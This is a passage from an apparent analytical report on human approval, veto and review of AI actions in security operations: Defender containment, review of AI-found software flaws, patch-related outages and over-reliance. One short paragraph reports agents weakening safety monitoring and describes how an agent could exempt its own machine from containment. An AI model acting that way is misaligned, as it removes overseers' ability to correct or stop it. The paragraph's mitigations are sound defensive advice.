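| Full | Defender removes them automatically | Automatic |
| Semi: approval for core folders | Automatic, except in operating system folders | Automatic |
| Semi: approval for non-temporary folders | Automatic only in temporary and download folders | Automatic |
| Semi: approval for all folders | Every removal waits for approval | Automatic |
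| No automated response | No automated investigation or removal | None for this group |

The fourth row could easily mislead a manager, because the documentation describes this level as requiring approval for "all remediation actions", but attack disruption can still isolate a computer without approval. An analyst at such an organisation acts as a validator who approves the deletion of a file, but only as a supervisor when the computer that holds it is isolated, even though isolation usually disrupts more work.

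Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* says that an action awaiting approval expires after seven days. Defender then treats it as rejected, so leaving a request unanswered has the same effect as deciding that the file is safe. On Target's timeline, a request made on 30 November would have expired on 7 December, five days after the theft began.

Microsoft has moved its customers away from prior approval. New organisations have started at full automation since August 2020, and *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (israelcohen, 2021), a post on the company's blog, announced the same change for existing customers who had signed up for preview features. Microsoft's main evidence is that customers on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware removed than those on lower levels. Some of that gap probably arose because customers on lower levels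 did not get round to approving removals, which supports automation. But customers chose their own levels, so other differences between them may also have contributed to the gap, and the figure leaves out any harmless files that Defender removed.

### What 99% precision means for containment

Attack disruption combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud services into one incident and identifies which assets the attacker controls. It can then disable an account, block other computers from communicating with a suspicious one, or isolate the suspicious computer itself. In May 2026, iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reported that automatic isolation was still in preview.

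Microsoft says it keeps confidence in containment actions at 99% or higher, by which it means the precision of its detectors. At 99%, about ten of every 1,000 containments would affect a legitimate user or machine.

Whether that is good enough depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the precision, G the extra damage that immediate containment prevents compared with waiting for an analyst, and D the damage done by a wrongful containment. If the analyst would have judged every case correctly, acting immediately is better when

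pG > (1 − p)D

which is the same as

D / G < p / (1 − p)

At 99% precision, the right-hand side is 99, so immediate action is the better choice unless a wrongful containment does more than 99 times as much damage as a correct one prevents. The AI in the earlier invented example, with 18 real attacks among 118 malicious verdicts, has a threshold of only 0.18, so an organisation should not let it isolate anything important by itself. The true thresholds are somewhat higher because real analysts sometimes reject a correct containment, as Target's team in effect did.

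The 99% figure comes from Microsoft's own classification of its detectors' hits, which combines machine learning outputs, links between signals and expert review. If the models that help classify an action tend to make the same errors as the models that triggered it, some mistakes will count as successes. The figure is also an average across customers, so an organisation with unusual but legitimate software may see more errors than most.

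### Exclusions and undo

Administrators can exempt accounts, groups of computers and network addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft advises against this, and exempting a group of computers also turns off automated investigation for that group. The systems an organisation most wants to exempt, such as the servers that run a hospital's records, are often the ones where an intruder would do the most harm. Exempting them prevents Defender from disrupting them by mistake, but also stops it from automatically containing an intruder who reaches them.

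Microsoft Defender uses partial containment for domain controllers, the servers that check everyone's logins, and for servers that handle network addresses, because cutting them off completely could disrupt the whole business. It blocks specific kinds of traffic and allows the rest. Microsoft says full automatic isolation is available only for onboarded workstations.

Microsoft also says that security teams can undo every automatic action. Microsoft's *View and manage actions in the Action center* lists isolating a device, quarantining a file and stopping a service as reversible. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how staff release computers and re-enable accounts once they finish investigating. An isolated computer stays connected to Defender's own services, which avoids the problem that McAfee's customers had in 2010.

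Undoing an action restores only the technical state. If Defender isolates the computer that controls a packaging line for 20 minutes, releasing the computer does not recover the lost production. Quarantining a file is easier to reverse than deleting it because the file still exists, and staff can study it if it turns out to be malicious.

Containment can also end when it shouldn't. Automatic isolation ends after a set period even if nobody has investigated, which limits the harm from a mistake but may reconnect a computer that an intruder still controls. Microsoft warns of a similar problem in organisations that run a script to regularly check that every current employee has an active account. During an attack, such a script could reactivate an account the attacker has stolen.

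### How much time a veto needs

Some systems announce an action and carry it out unless a person objects within a fixed window. Suppose a supervisor takes 15 minutes on average to respond to such a notice, and that the chance of a response in the next minute stays the same however long the notice has been waiting. Response times then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance of a response within t minutes is

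1 − e^(−t/15)

This gives the supervisor about a 12% chance of responding within a 2-minute window and about an 86% chance within a 30-minute window. To respond within two minutes nine times out of ten, the supervisor would need an average response time of 52 seconds, which is hardly enough to open the logs and too short to investigate.

Supervisors who respond in time must also make the right decision. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw a false malicious verdict rejected it 46% of the time. If supervisors who responded in time caught wrongful isolations at the same rate, they would stop about 6% of them with a 2-minute veto window and about 40% with a 30-minute window. These are only rough guesses, because judging an isolation is harder in some ways than judging an email.

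A longer window gives the attacker more time. In CrowdStrike's figures, mentioned earlier, criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average to spread beyond the first machine, and the fastest took 27 seconds. A supervisor with a 15-minute average would respond within 27 seconds only 3% of the time. If intruders' times are also exponential, with a mean of 29 minutes, and both times start at the same moment, the supervisor responds first with probability 29 / (29 + 15), or 66%. This is lower than the supervisor's 86% chance of responding within 29 minutes because intruders' times vary too.

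The same assumptions allow a comparison of four arrangements. In all of them the supervisor always judges correctly and can confirm a containment early as well as cancel it:

| Arrangement | Real attack: intruder spreads before containment | False alarm: wrongful containment takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Contain immediately, reverse later | 0% | 100% |
| Contain after 2 minutes unless vetoed | 6% | 88% |
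| Contain after 30 minutes unless vetoed | 32% | 14% |
| Contain only after approval | 34% | 0% |

The 2-minute veto works much like immediate containment, and the 30-minute veto much like prior approval. A short veto window therefore adds very little human control. The long window has one advantage over prior approval, because the system eventually contains the attack even if nobody answers. The exponential model does not capture this advantage because it assumes that somebody always answers eventually. In a SOC without a night shift, an alert raised at 3 a.m. may get no response until 9 a.m.

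Busy periods weaken all the arrangements that depend on a quick answer. If several simultaneous incidents raise the supervisor's average response time to an hour, the chance of a veto falls to 3% with a two-minute window and 39% with a thirty-minute window.

### Which actions suit approval, veto and reversal

For *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts from 23 organisations between November 2023 and January 2024 about how much freedom they would give AI. Most were managers, with an average of 15 years in the field. They discussed five levels of autonomy: the AI supports a decision, acts after approval, acts unless a person vetoes it, acts and then informs a person, or acts without informing anyone.

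The experts weighed how well the task suited an AI, how urgent it was, how much they trusted the system, how far a mistake could spread and whether they could reverse it. When an attack would do serious damage and the AI's action was reversible, they preferred to let it act, even too quickly, and undo the action later. They were much more cautious about actions that could shut down a company, and about medical systems and critical infrastructure.

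Roch and colleagues give isolating machines during a major incident as an example of work that needs prior approval, and they class it as not time-critical. That is hard to reconcile with what one manager told them about ransomware (malware that locks an organisation's files until it pays). The manager said the time from first infection to outbreak "is sometimes less than an hour", and that people had to keep up, but also had "relatively little trust in systems that act autonomously". Many security chiefs probably hold both views, and neither is unreasonable.

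These interviews are evidence of what experienced people wanted in early 2024, when most of them were imagining AI tools they did not yet use. Defender now isolates workstations without approval, contrary to what many of them preferred. Some may have changed their minds since.

The experts wanted at least a veto over actions that were far-reaching or hard to reverse, although Roch and colleagues noticed that the experts had trouble applying this level to real tasks. A veto seems a poor fit for such actions, because if the supervisor is away from the desk, the action goes ahead and may be hard to undo. Prior approval is safer, because the system keeps running unless the supervisor approves the action.

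An organisation can start by asking what should happen if no supervisor responds. If an ordinary laptop begins encrypting files at night, the system should isolate it immediately, since at worst one employee loses some work and an analyst can reconnect the machine in the morning. The same reasoning applies to quarantining a file or ending a login session. The system should wait for approval before wiping a server or disconnecting a factory, and somebody should be on call to give it. A veto works best when a delay does little harm and the action is fairly safe anyway. For example, after a suspected leak, the system could make a department change its passwords at the end of the day unless a supervisor objects.

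A machine's use matters as much as the action taken on it. Isolating a laptop in the accounts department is routine, but isolating an identical one in an operating theatre may not be. An organisation can only write rules that reflect this if it keeps an accurate list of what each machine is for.

### Faster containment in US guidance

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and dated 30 November, warns about tools that use language models to automate stages of an attack. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The tools exploit the same weaknesses as earlier attacks, but they let attackers work faster and against more targets. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance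 on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports that the FBI followed on 1 December with a six-step approach aimed at faster responses.

CISA advises organisations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions during an incident". *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) describes this as advance authorisation. A person stays in charge of each containment but doesn't have to wait for permission. CISA neither recommends nor advises against letting software contain attacks by itself.

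How much advance authorisation helps depends on how much of the response time is spent seeking approval. Suppose that, of the 15 minutes in the earlier example, the analyst spends five noticing and judging the alert and ten trying to reach a manager who can authorise isolation. Advance authorisation cuts the average to five minutes and raises the chance of beating the average intruder from 66% to 85%. If the analyst already has authority and the delay comes from having forty other alerts to read, the chance stays at 66%.

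Testing matters too, because a team that isolates a server in a drill may discover before an attack that the payroll system depends on it. CISA also recommends practising how to preserve evidence, such as memory and disk copies, because fast containment can destroy evidence if it involves switching a machine off.

In October 2026, CISA also published guidance with the standards agency NIST and the National Security Agency on AI agents that go wrong. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. The same month, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

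Such behaviour would undermine any veto or undo button that the agent could change. In Defender, a security administrator can edit the list of exempted machines, so an agent with that role could exempt the machine it runs on. A SOC can reduce this risk by giving a containment agent permission to isolate machines but not to edit exemptions, logs or notifications, and by keeping a way to cut the agent off that does not depend on the agent.

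### The dispute over removing prior approval

A strong argument for automatic containment is that human approval can be too slow. Approval takes minutes if someone is watching but hours otherwise, and at Target even two days were not enough. Microsoft, which sells automatic containment, calls full automation "reliable, efficient, and safe" and recommends it to all customers. Roch and colleagues, who don't sell such a product, also worry that giving an expert the final say on everything could leave an AI unable to react in critical situations.

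Opponents can point to the scale of automated mistakes. A faulty detection rule can isolate every machine that matches it before anyone has read the first notice, whereas an analyst who wrongly isolates a laptop affects only that laptop. McAfee's 2010 update is a fair example of a large-scale automated mistake. Attackers could also exploit automatic containment by making a harmless server look infected, so that the defences take it offline. Most of the accuracy figures cited in favour of automatic containment come from vendors.

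The two sides disagree mainly about the risk of a widespread mistake, and less about speed. For a single workstation, the case for acting first and reversing later is good if precision really is near 99% and somebody reviews each isolation soon afterwards. The case gets much weaker as the number of affected machines grows, because the errors are no longer independent. One bad rule can wrongly isolate 500 machines even when precision averages 99%.

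A cap on automatic isolation would address some of this. The system might isolate up to ten workstations an hour by itself and need approval for any more. Fast ransomware could also reach the cap, so approval requests should go to somebody who can answer within a minute or two, with a summary of what the affected machines have in common. This would reserve quick human answers, the SOC's scarcest resource, for the few cases where a mistake could be very large.

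Microsoft first runs new detectors in audit mode, where they record what they would have done but change nothing. A SOC can also test its own containment rules this way before enabling them. If a rule would have isolated 100 machines in a trial and analysts find that three were harmless, its measured precision is 97%, which gives a threshold for D / G of about 32. With only 100 cases, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 91%, which would lower the threshold to about 10. A threshold of 10 would still justify isolating ordinary laptops automatically, but perhaps not the computers on a hospital ward.

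## Validating software flaws and patches found by AI

A security operations center (SOC) may have only minutes to contain an intruder. There is usually more time to deal with a software flaw, so someone can check an AI's report before anyone acts on it. This validator is often unpaid, because volunteers maintain much of the open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) that companies and governments depend on.

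### From a report to a safe fix

Suppose an AI reports that an image viewer writes past the end of the memory set aside for a picture, and attaches a picture that triggers the bug. The maintainers first try to reproduce the problem. They can build the viewer with AddressSanitizer, a tool that halts a program when it touches memory it shouldn't, and open the picture. If the program halts, the bug is real, however poor the AI's explanation. If it doesn't, the report may still be right, because the maintainers may be using a different version or different settings from the AI.

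They then judge how severe the flaw is. If the viewer opens emailed pictures automatically, an attacker might be able to take over a computer by sending one, but if only an administrator can load pictures, the same bug matters much less. Next they write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and test whether it breaks anything else. Finally, organisations that use the viewer install the patch, ideally on a few machines first.

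| Step | What a machine can settle | What takes knowledge of the software and its users |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | Whether a given input triggers the error | Whether the behaviour is a fault or intended |
| Judge severity | Whether an attack works on a test system | Who could carry it out in practice, and what they would gain |
| Write a patch | Whether the original input still triggers the error | Whether similar inputs do |
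| Test for side effects | Whether the existing tests pass | What users rely on that no test covers |
| Deploy in stages | Whether patched machines restart and respond | Which machines to patch first, and when to stop |

The first two steps can give very different results. In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sent the browser maker Mozilla 112 reports of bugs that Claude had found in Firefox. All were real bugs, but they led to only 22 registered vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

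### What curl's maintainers spent on bad reports

Curl is a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in July 2025 that the project was receiving about two security reports a week. About 20% were what he called AI slop, plausible text about flaws that did not exist. About 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Three or four members of the seven-person security team dealt with each report, and each spent half an hour to three hours on it.

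If each reviewer spends only half an hour on a report, the team spends about 1.75 hours on it. That amounts to roughly 12 hours of checking per real vulnerability if 15% of reports are valid, and 35 hours if 5% are, not counting time spent on fixes.

In January 2026 Stenberg announced the end of curl's bug bounty, which had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. He hoped to remove the incentive to send unchecked reports. A 1% chance of a $500 reward is worth only $5 on average, but that can be enough incentive when a language model makes a report almost free to write, and the curl team then spends nearly two hours on the report.

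Stenberg did not object to AI tools themselves. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible bugs found with AI-based code analysers. The project made about 50 fixes as a result, and Stenberg praised the tools. By spring 2026 Stenberg reported that the slop had nearly stopped and that curl was receiving a growing number of good reports. These can take longer to handle than slop because each valid one needs a severity rating, a patch, a test and a public announcement.

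Findings from better tools still needed human validation. In May 2026 Stenberg described a scan of curl by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its ability to find and exploit flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, at low severity, and judged three to be behaviour already described in curl's documentation and the last to be an ordinary bug. Curl presumably did behave as the model described in those three cases, so the maintainers needed to know curl's documented behaviour to reject them, and reproducing the findings would not have been enough.

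### Anthropic's reviewers

Anthropic's model looks for software flaws and tries to trigger them, and a second run of the model checks whether each finding is real and important. Paid security contractors then validate the serious ones before Anthropic reports them to the software's maintainers. This spares volunteers much of the work of handling false reports.

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports, and had come within one level on 98%. A larger count from late May is less flattering. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had by then examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical:

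| Reviewers' conclusion | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9% |

Nearly a third of the real flaws were therefore less serious than the model had estimated. Sampling may explain some of the gap between the two results, because the May count covers only flaws with the top two ratings, and a reviewer who disagrees with such a high rating will usually lower it. The 89% also means less if the contractors saw the model's rating before giving their own.

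By late May the model had rated 6,202 findings high or critical, and about 4,450 of them still awaited human review. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Both backlogs may have changed in the six months since, but at that point hiring more reviewers would mainly have added to the maintainers' backlog.

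### A PHP flaw that waited two years

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind most websites. In October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports the PHP Foundation's account, which traces the history of one of the flaws back to a 2024 security audit. PHP's developers could not agree on a fix. They worried that it would break existing programs, create new ways to overload a server, or require changes to many extensions maintained by others. They also knew of no way to use the flaw to run code on a server, and the few people who understood that part of PHP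 had many other duties. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months, until a review by AI companies in August 2026 drew serious attention to both flaws. AI seems to have helped more by making the older flaw urgent than by discovering it.

The developers' worries about side effects were reasonable, but the delay shows that careful review can also do harm. Once the flaws became public, there was no time left for it. On the day of the release, the NSA, the US agency responsible for signals intelligence and for securing classified systems, advised organisations to patch immediately or take affected systems offline. Companies and governments took down hundreds of websites. A patch can also stop the attack that everyone has tested but leave a similar one open. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by 19 November PHP had patched seven more critical problems,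 one of them an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a run of outages hit large American organisations. Writing in Fortune, Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, linked some of them to botched patches for flaws that AI had found. The evidence is much better for some cases than for others:

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given | Link to AI-found flaws |
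|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and other services | A dormant defect, exposed by maintenance and heavy traffic | None established |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic network, stopping departures nationwide for hours | Two incompatible types of router | None established |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Online banking | A software bug in a hardware system | Alleged, unconfirmed by the bank |
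| 17 November | NSA | Classified internal network | Patching of PHP | Plausible, unconfirmed |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update | None established |

The NSA's three-day network disruption is the clearest example of a patch causing an outage. The agency mentioned only "routine maintenance", according to *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026). But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to PHP maintenance, as did several sources in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports Clayton's explanation that some systems did not come back up as expected after patching.

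Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that it is unknown whether AI had found the flaw behind that patch. PHP2Shell is an obvious candidate for the flaw, since the NSA had called for urgent patching four weeks earlier, but this is an inference.

The cause of the bank outages is more disputed. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches caused the NSA's outage and the "banking outages". The Washington Sun reported, from three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress much the same. Stanciuc (2026) repeats this in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* but notes that her publication had not verified it. JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug in an on-premise hardware system". Its statement did not mention a patch, though a patch could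 have introduced or exposed the bug.

Even the number of affected banks is uncertain. Forlini lists Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, report that Bank of America's services were working and that the problem mainly affected Chase customers and people trying to exchange money with them. Customers of other banks who reported an outage may have been trying to pay a Chase customer.

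The two largest disruptions do not fit the explanation well. The FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, said that two types of router were incompatible and that moving a circuit from copper to fibre had worsened the conflict until messages flooded the system, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that the head of the FAA traced the trouble to an attempt to install new equipment in Arkansas on 21 October. That was modernisation work, and neither account mentions a security patch.

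Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft's defect came from a July update. It did no visible damage until 12 November, when three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the email servers, and North American use was at its peak.

Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate events linked to "maintenance and technical changes", not a coordinated attack. Senator Chuck Schumer found the timing too coincidental and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge that view. But a surge in patches could cause a cluster of outages without any coordination. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Stanciuc cites. In November, Microsoft addressed more than 1,200, nearly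 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

If each fix had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious failure, 60 fixes would have about a 6% chance of causing at least one, and 1,200 would have about a 70% chance. The failure rate is invented, and no organisation uses every Microsoft product. But the example shows how a rise in the number of patches can make outages common even if reviewers check each patch as carefully as before.

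### What the reviewers were checking

Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors patching flaws that Mythos had exposed, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites. None of these accounts suggests that people were absent from the process.

Two other comments also support the idea that review was rushed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at a company selling automated attack testing, told The Straits Times that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without the full cycle of tests. Both were describing the industry in general, so this can't establish what happened at the NSA or at Chase.

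Reviewers may also have overlooked how a patch would affect other systems. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, told Forlini, "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." That would fit the NSA's outage, in which the danger of an unpatched PHP server was clear, but the network failed because some systems did not restart properly. The NSA's October advice covers taking an inventory, patching, extra logging and going offline. It does not mention testing a patch first, which is understandable in an emergency of that size.

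A reviewer who carefully tested Microsoft's update on standard Windows would also have missed its defect. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that the defect existed only in a configuration used for the company's email service. To catch it, somebody had to ask how that service would behave under heavy load with some servers missing.

Approving a patch requires judging both how dangerous the flaw is and how much the patch could disrupt the system. Different people are usually equipped to make these judgements. The security team understands the danger, while the team that runs the system knows what depends on it and when it is busiest. If one person makes the decision alone, they will probably judge only the danger, because that is what the AI's report describes. A second sign-off from the team that runs the system would take little effort for a payroll server, but it would be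 hard to get for 1,200 fixes a month.

### Which remedies would help

Requiring a working reproduction is the easiest way to filter out invented flaws. A researcher who has found a real memory error can usually supply the input that triggers it, and a machine can check that input before a maintainer reads the report. But projects should require only a reproducible fault, not a complete attack. PHP's developers put off dealing with a real flaw partly because nobody had shown them how to exploit it. Projects also need a way to make exceptions, because some flaws, such as those that depend on exact timing, are hard to reproduce.

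Limits on submissions prevent long queues, which reduce the attention reviewers can give each report. But a flat limit would have blocked Rogers, whose long list led to about 50 fixes in curl. A project could instead allow each newcomer one or two open reports at first and raise the limit as reports prove valid. Even then, a flaw stays unpatched while its report waits, and attackers with similar AI tools may find it. Maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down accepted that risk to have time to make sound repairs.

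Automated tests are most useful when they preserve what people have learned. If maintainers keep the input that triggered each flaw, a machine can check every later version against it in seconds. AI can also write new tests, but if a model gets the program's intended behaviour wrong, it may write a bad patch and a test that the patch passes. The organisation installing the patch also needs to run its own tests, on a copy of its real system with realistic traffic.

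Staged release limits the damage from whatever the tests miss. If a patch stops a share q of servers from restarting, the chance that a first group of n randomly chosen servers reveals the problem is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a patch breaks one server in 200, installing it on 100 servers first has a 39% chance of revealing the problem, and installing it on 600 has a 95% chance. Choosing varied machines for the first group helps, because failures tend to concentrate in unusual configurations. Staging works only for problems that appear quickly. Microsoft's July defect took about four months to appear, far longer than anyone would hold back a security fix.

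Staging also leaves some machines exposed for longer. Let r be the daily chance that an attacker exploits the flaw, d the days of delay and L the loss from an attack. Let b be the chance that the patch is bad, D the damage if everyone installs it at once, and s the share of that damage that staging prevents. Staging is the better choice when

r × d × L < s × b × D

Suppose an attack would cost $5 million, a bad patch would cost $2 million, one patch in 100 is bad, and staging over three days prevents 90% of the damage from a bad patch. Staging then prevents an expected $18,000 in damage, so it is worthwhile as long as the daily chance of attack is below 0.12%. The chance could easily be higher for a public web server with a flaw like PHP2Shell, in which case the organisation should patch at once. If the service can be interrupted briefly, taking it offline gives time to test the patch.

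Most flaws are probably well below the threshold. The Straits Times reported that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which 1,363 (1.4%) were known to have been exploited. The true share is higher because some attacks go undetected, and it may rise as AI helps attackers work out flaws from published patches. Still, an organisation that rushes every patch because a few are urgent takes on a large risk of outages for little extra protection.

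None of this increases the number of people who can write a fix. Bank of America could assign 4,000 people to patching, but they cannot install a PHP patch until PHP's small group of core developers has written one. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April 2026, a modest sum given how many flaws its model was finding. More funding could free people who already understand PHP's internals from other work, but training new people would take time. Steinhauer expects discoveries to peak and then decline as projects fix the underlying problems. If so, banks may need extra staff only temporarily, while maintainers will have to keep supporting the fixes they made in a hurry.

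Paying maintainers also makes more sense than paying for reports when AI can produce reports in bulk. Curl's bounty rewarded people for finding flaws, a skill that was once scarce, but by 2026 the project was short of time to check the reported flaws and fix the code.

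## How checking declines with routine use: evidence from practitioners and experiments

Many people who patch software flaws lack the time to check AI findings properly, but people who do have time may also stop checking once a tool has worked well for months. Security practitioners seem to fear this decline in checking more than the AI's own mistakes. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees, who had all used language models, were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

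The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Each participant listed possible uses for language models in a SOC, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design. The researchers then presented five risks (invented content, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance) and asked how serious each one was.

Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost every interview, mainly because it leads to false negatives. One security chief described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." However, the ranking covers only the risks on the researchers' list, and their definition of over-reliance as "excessive dependence" already implies harm.

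Participants named seven human factors that lead people to rely on the AI too much:

| Factor | How it weakens checking, according to participants |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about a subject trust automated suggestions more |
| Familiarisation | Constant use makes people less able to check independently |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, people drift towards accepting everything |
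| Time pressure | A heavy workload makes the AI's answer a tempting shortcut |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people think less critically |
| Presentation bias | A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation |
| Identification | People feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI |

### How one skipped review becomes a habit

A participant who manages a SOC in the United States described how the decline might begin. People use a language model in daily life, find that it works and start to trust it. They then use it for security work, where it also works. At some point they skip the review "because it's easier, right?" They keep skipping it, until the model is making more and more of the decisions "and we are not even noticing it".

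The manager was apparently predicting this danger rather than reporting something they had seen. The danger is plausible, though, because skipping a review seldom has visible consequences. In the earlier invented example, two of the AI's 9,882 benign verdicts were wrong. An analyst who skipped 1,000 of those reviews would have an 81% chance of missing nothing, and one who did miss an attack might never find out.

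False positives are much easier to notice. The same manager said a language model kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as suspicious. Analysts who see errors like that learn to doubt the AI's alarms, but have no similar experience to make them doubt its benign verdicts. This may partly explain why analysts at the university often overruled the assistant's malicious verdicts but never its benign ones.

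Interviews are good evidence of what practitioners worry about and how they explain their own behaviour, but they can't show how often people skip reviews or whether these seven factors are the cause. A few participants admitted they did not always verify the AI's output. The true number may be higher because, as Thurner and colleagues acknowledge, people may overstate how carefully they check.

Surveys have the same problem. For *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 security professionals, mostly about older machine learning tools. They found that 19% highly trusted AI recommendations and 57% had no formal training in AI. But analysts who distrust a tool may still approve its verdicts without checking them when many more are waiting.

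### Why people miss rare attacks

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a well-established finding called the prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, looked for the same effect in email. Each participant did simulated office work involving 300 emails, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1%, 5% or 20%) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve, so each halving of the attack rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox", in which a filter that blocks more attacks makes people worse at spotting the ones that get through.

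The study had only 33 participants, all of them students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). If they were split evenly, the 1% group had 11 people, who saw 33 attacks in total. *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023) tried to replicate the result with real emails and found no significant difference in misses between phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) reported three further experiments and concluded that rarity can affect how people classify emails. But the participants detected phishing at close to chance levels, so the results may not apply to trained analysts.

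The evidence from other kinds of search is much stronger. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, with tasks ranging from finding letters to reading medical images. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. There were signs of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

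Experience does not seem to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals, who were radiologists or airport security staff. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested specialists in a hospital's breast screening service. The researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. The specialists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work.

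The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every item whether they were right. Analysts rarely learn whether an alert they closed was really harmless, which suggests a weaker effect in a SOC. But most of the experiments used target rates of 2–5%, and attacks among alerts judged benign can be a hundred times rarer, which suggests a stronger effect.

Some of the shift is also reasonable. Let p be the share of alerts that are attacks, F the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from a missed attack. An analyst should flag an alert when the evidence is more than

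(1 − p)F / (pL)

times as likely to come from an attack as from harmless activity. At a rate of 20%, this is 4F / L, and at 1% it is 99F / L. So an analyst should demand about 25 times as much evidence when attacks are 1% of alerts. But if a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% is still only about 0.1. The analyst should flag even alerts whose evidence points somewhat towards harmless activity, and many people probably don't.

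### What happens when the AI's advice is wrong

A benign verdict also gives people a reason to expect no attack. This may explain why analysts in Microsoft's trial missed 46% of attacks that were wrongly labelled benign, compared with 17% of attacks that had no verdict. The trial could not show how this effect changes as analysts gain experience with the tool.

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants triaged a longer sequence of simulated alerts with an AI that sometimes gave misleading recommendations. As the session went on, some accepted more recommendations, decided faster and described their later choices as "obvious". Others lost trust after an early error and kept overriding the AI even when it was right. Both habits tended to last once formed.

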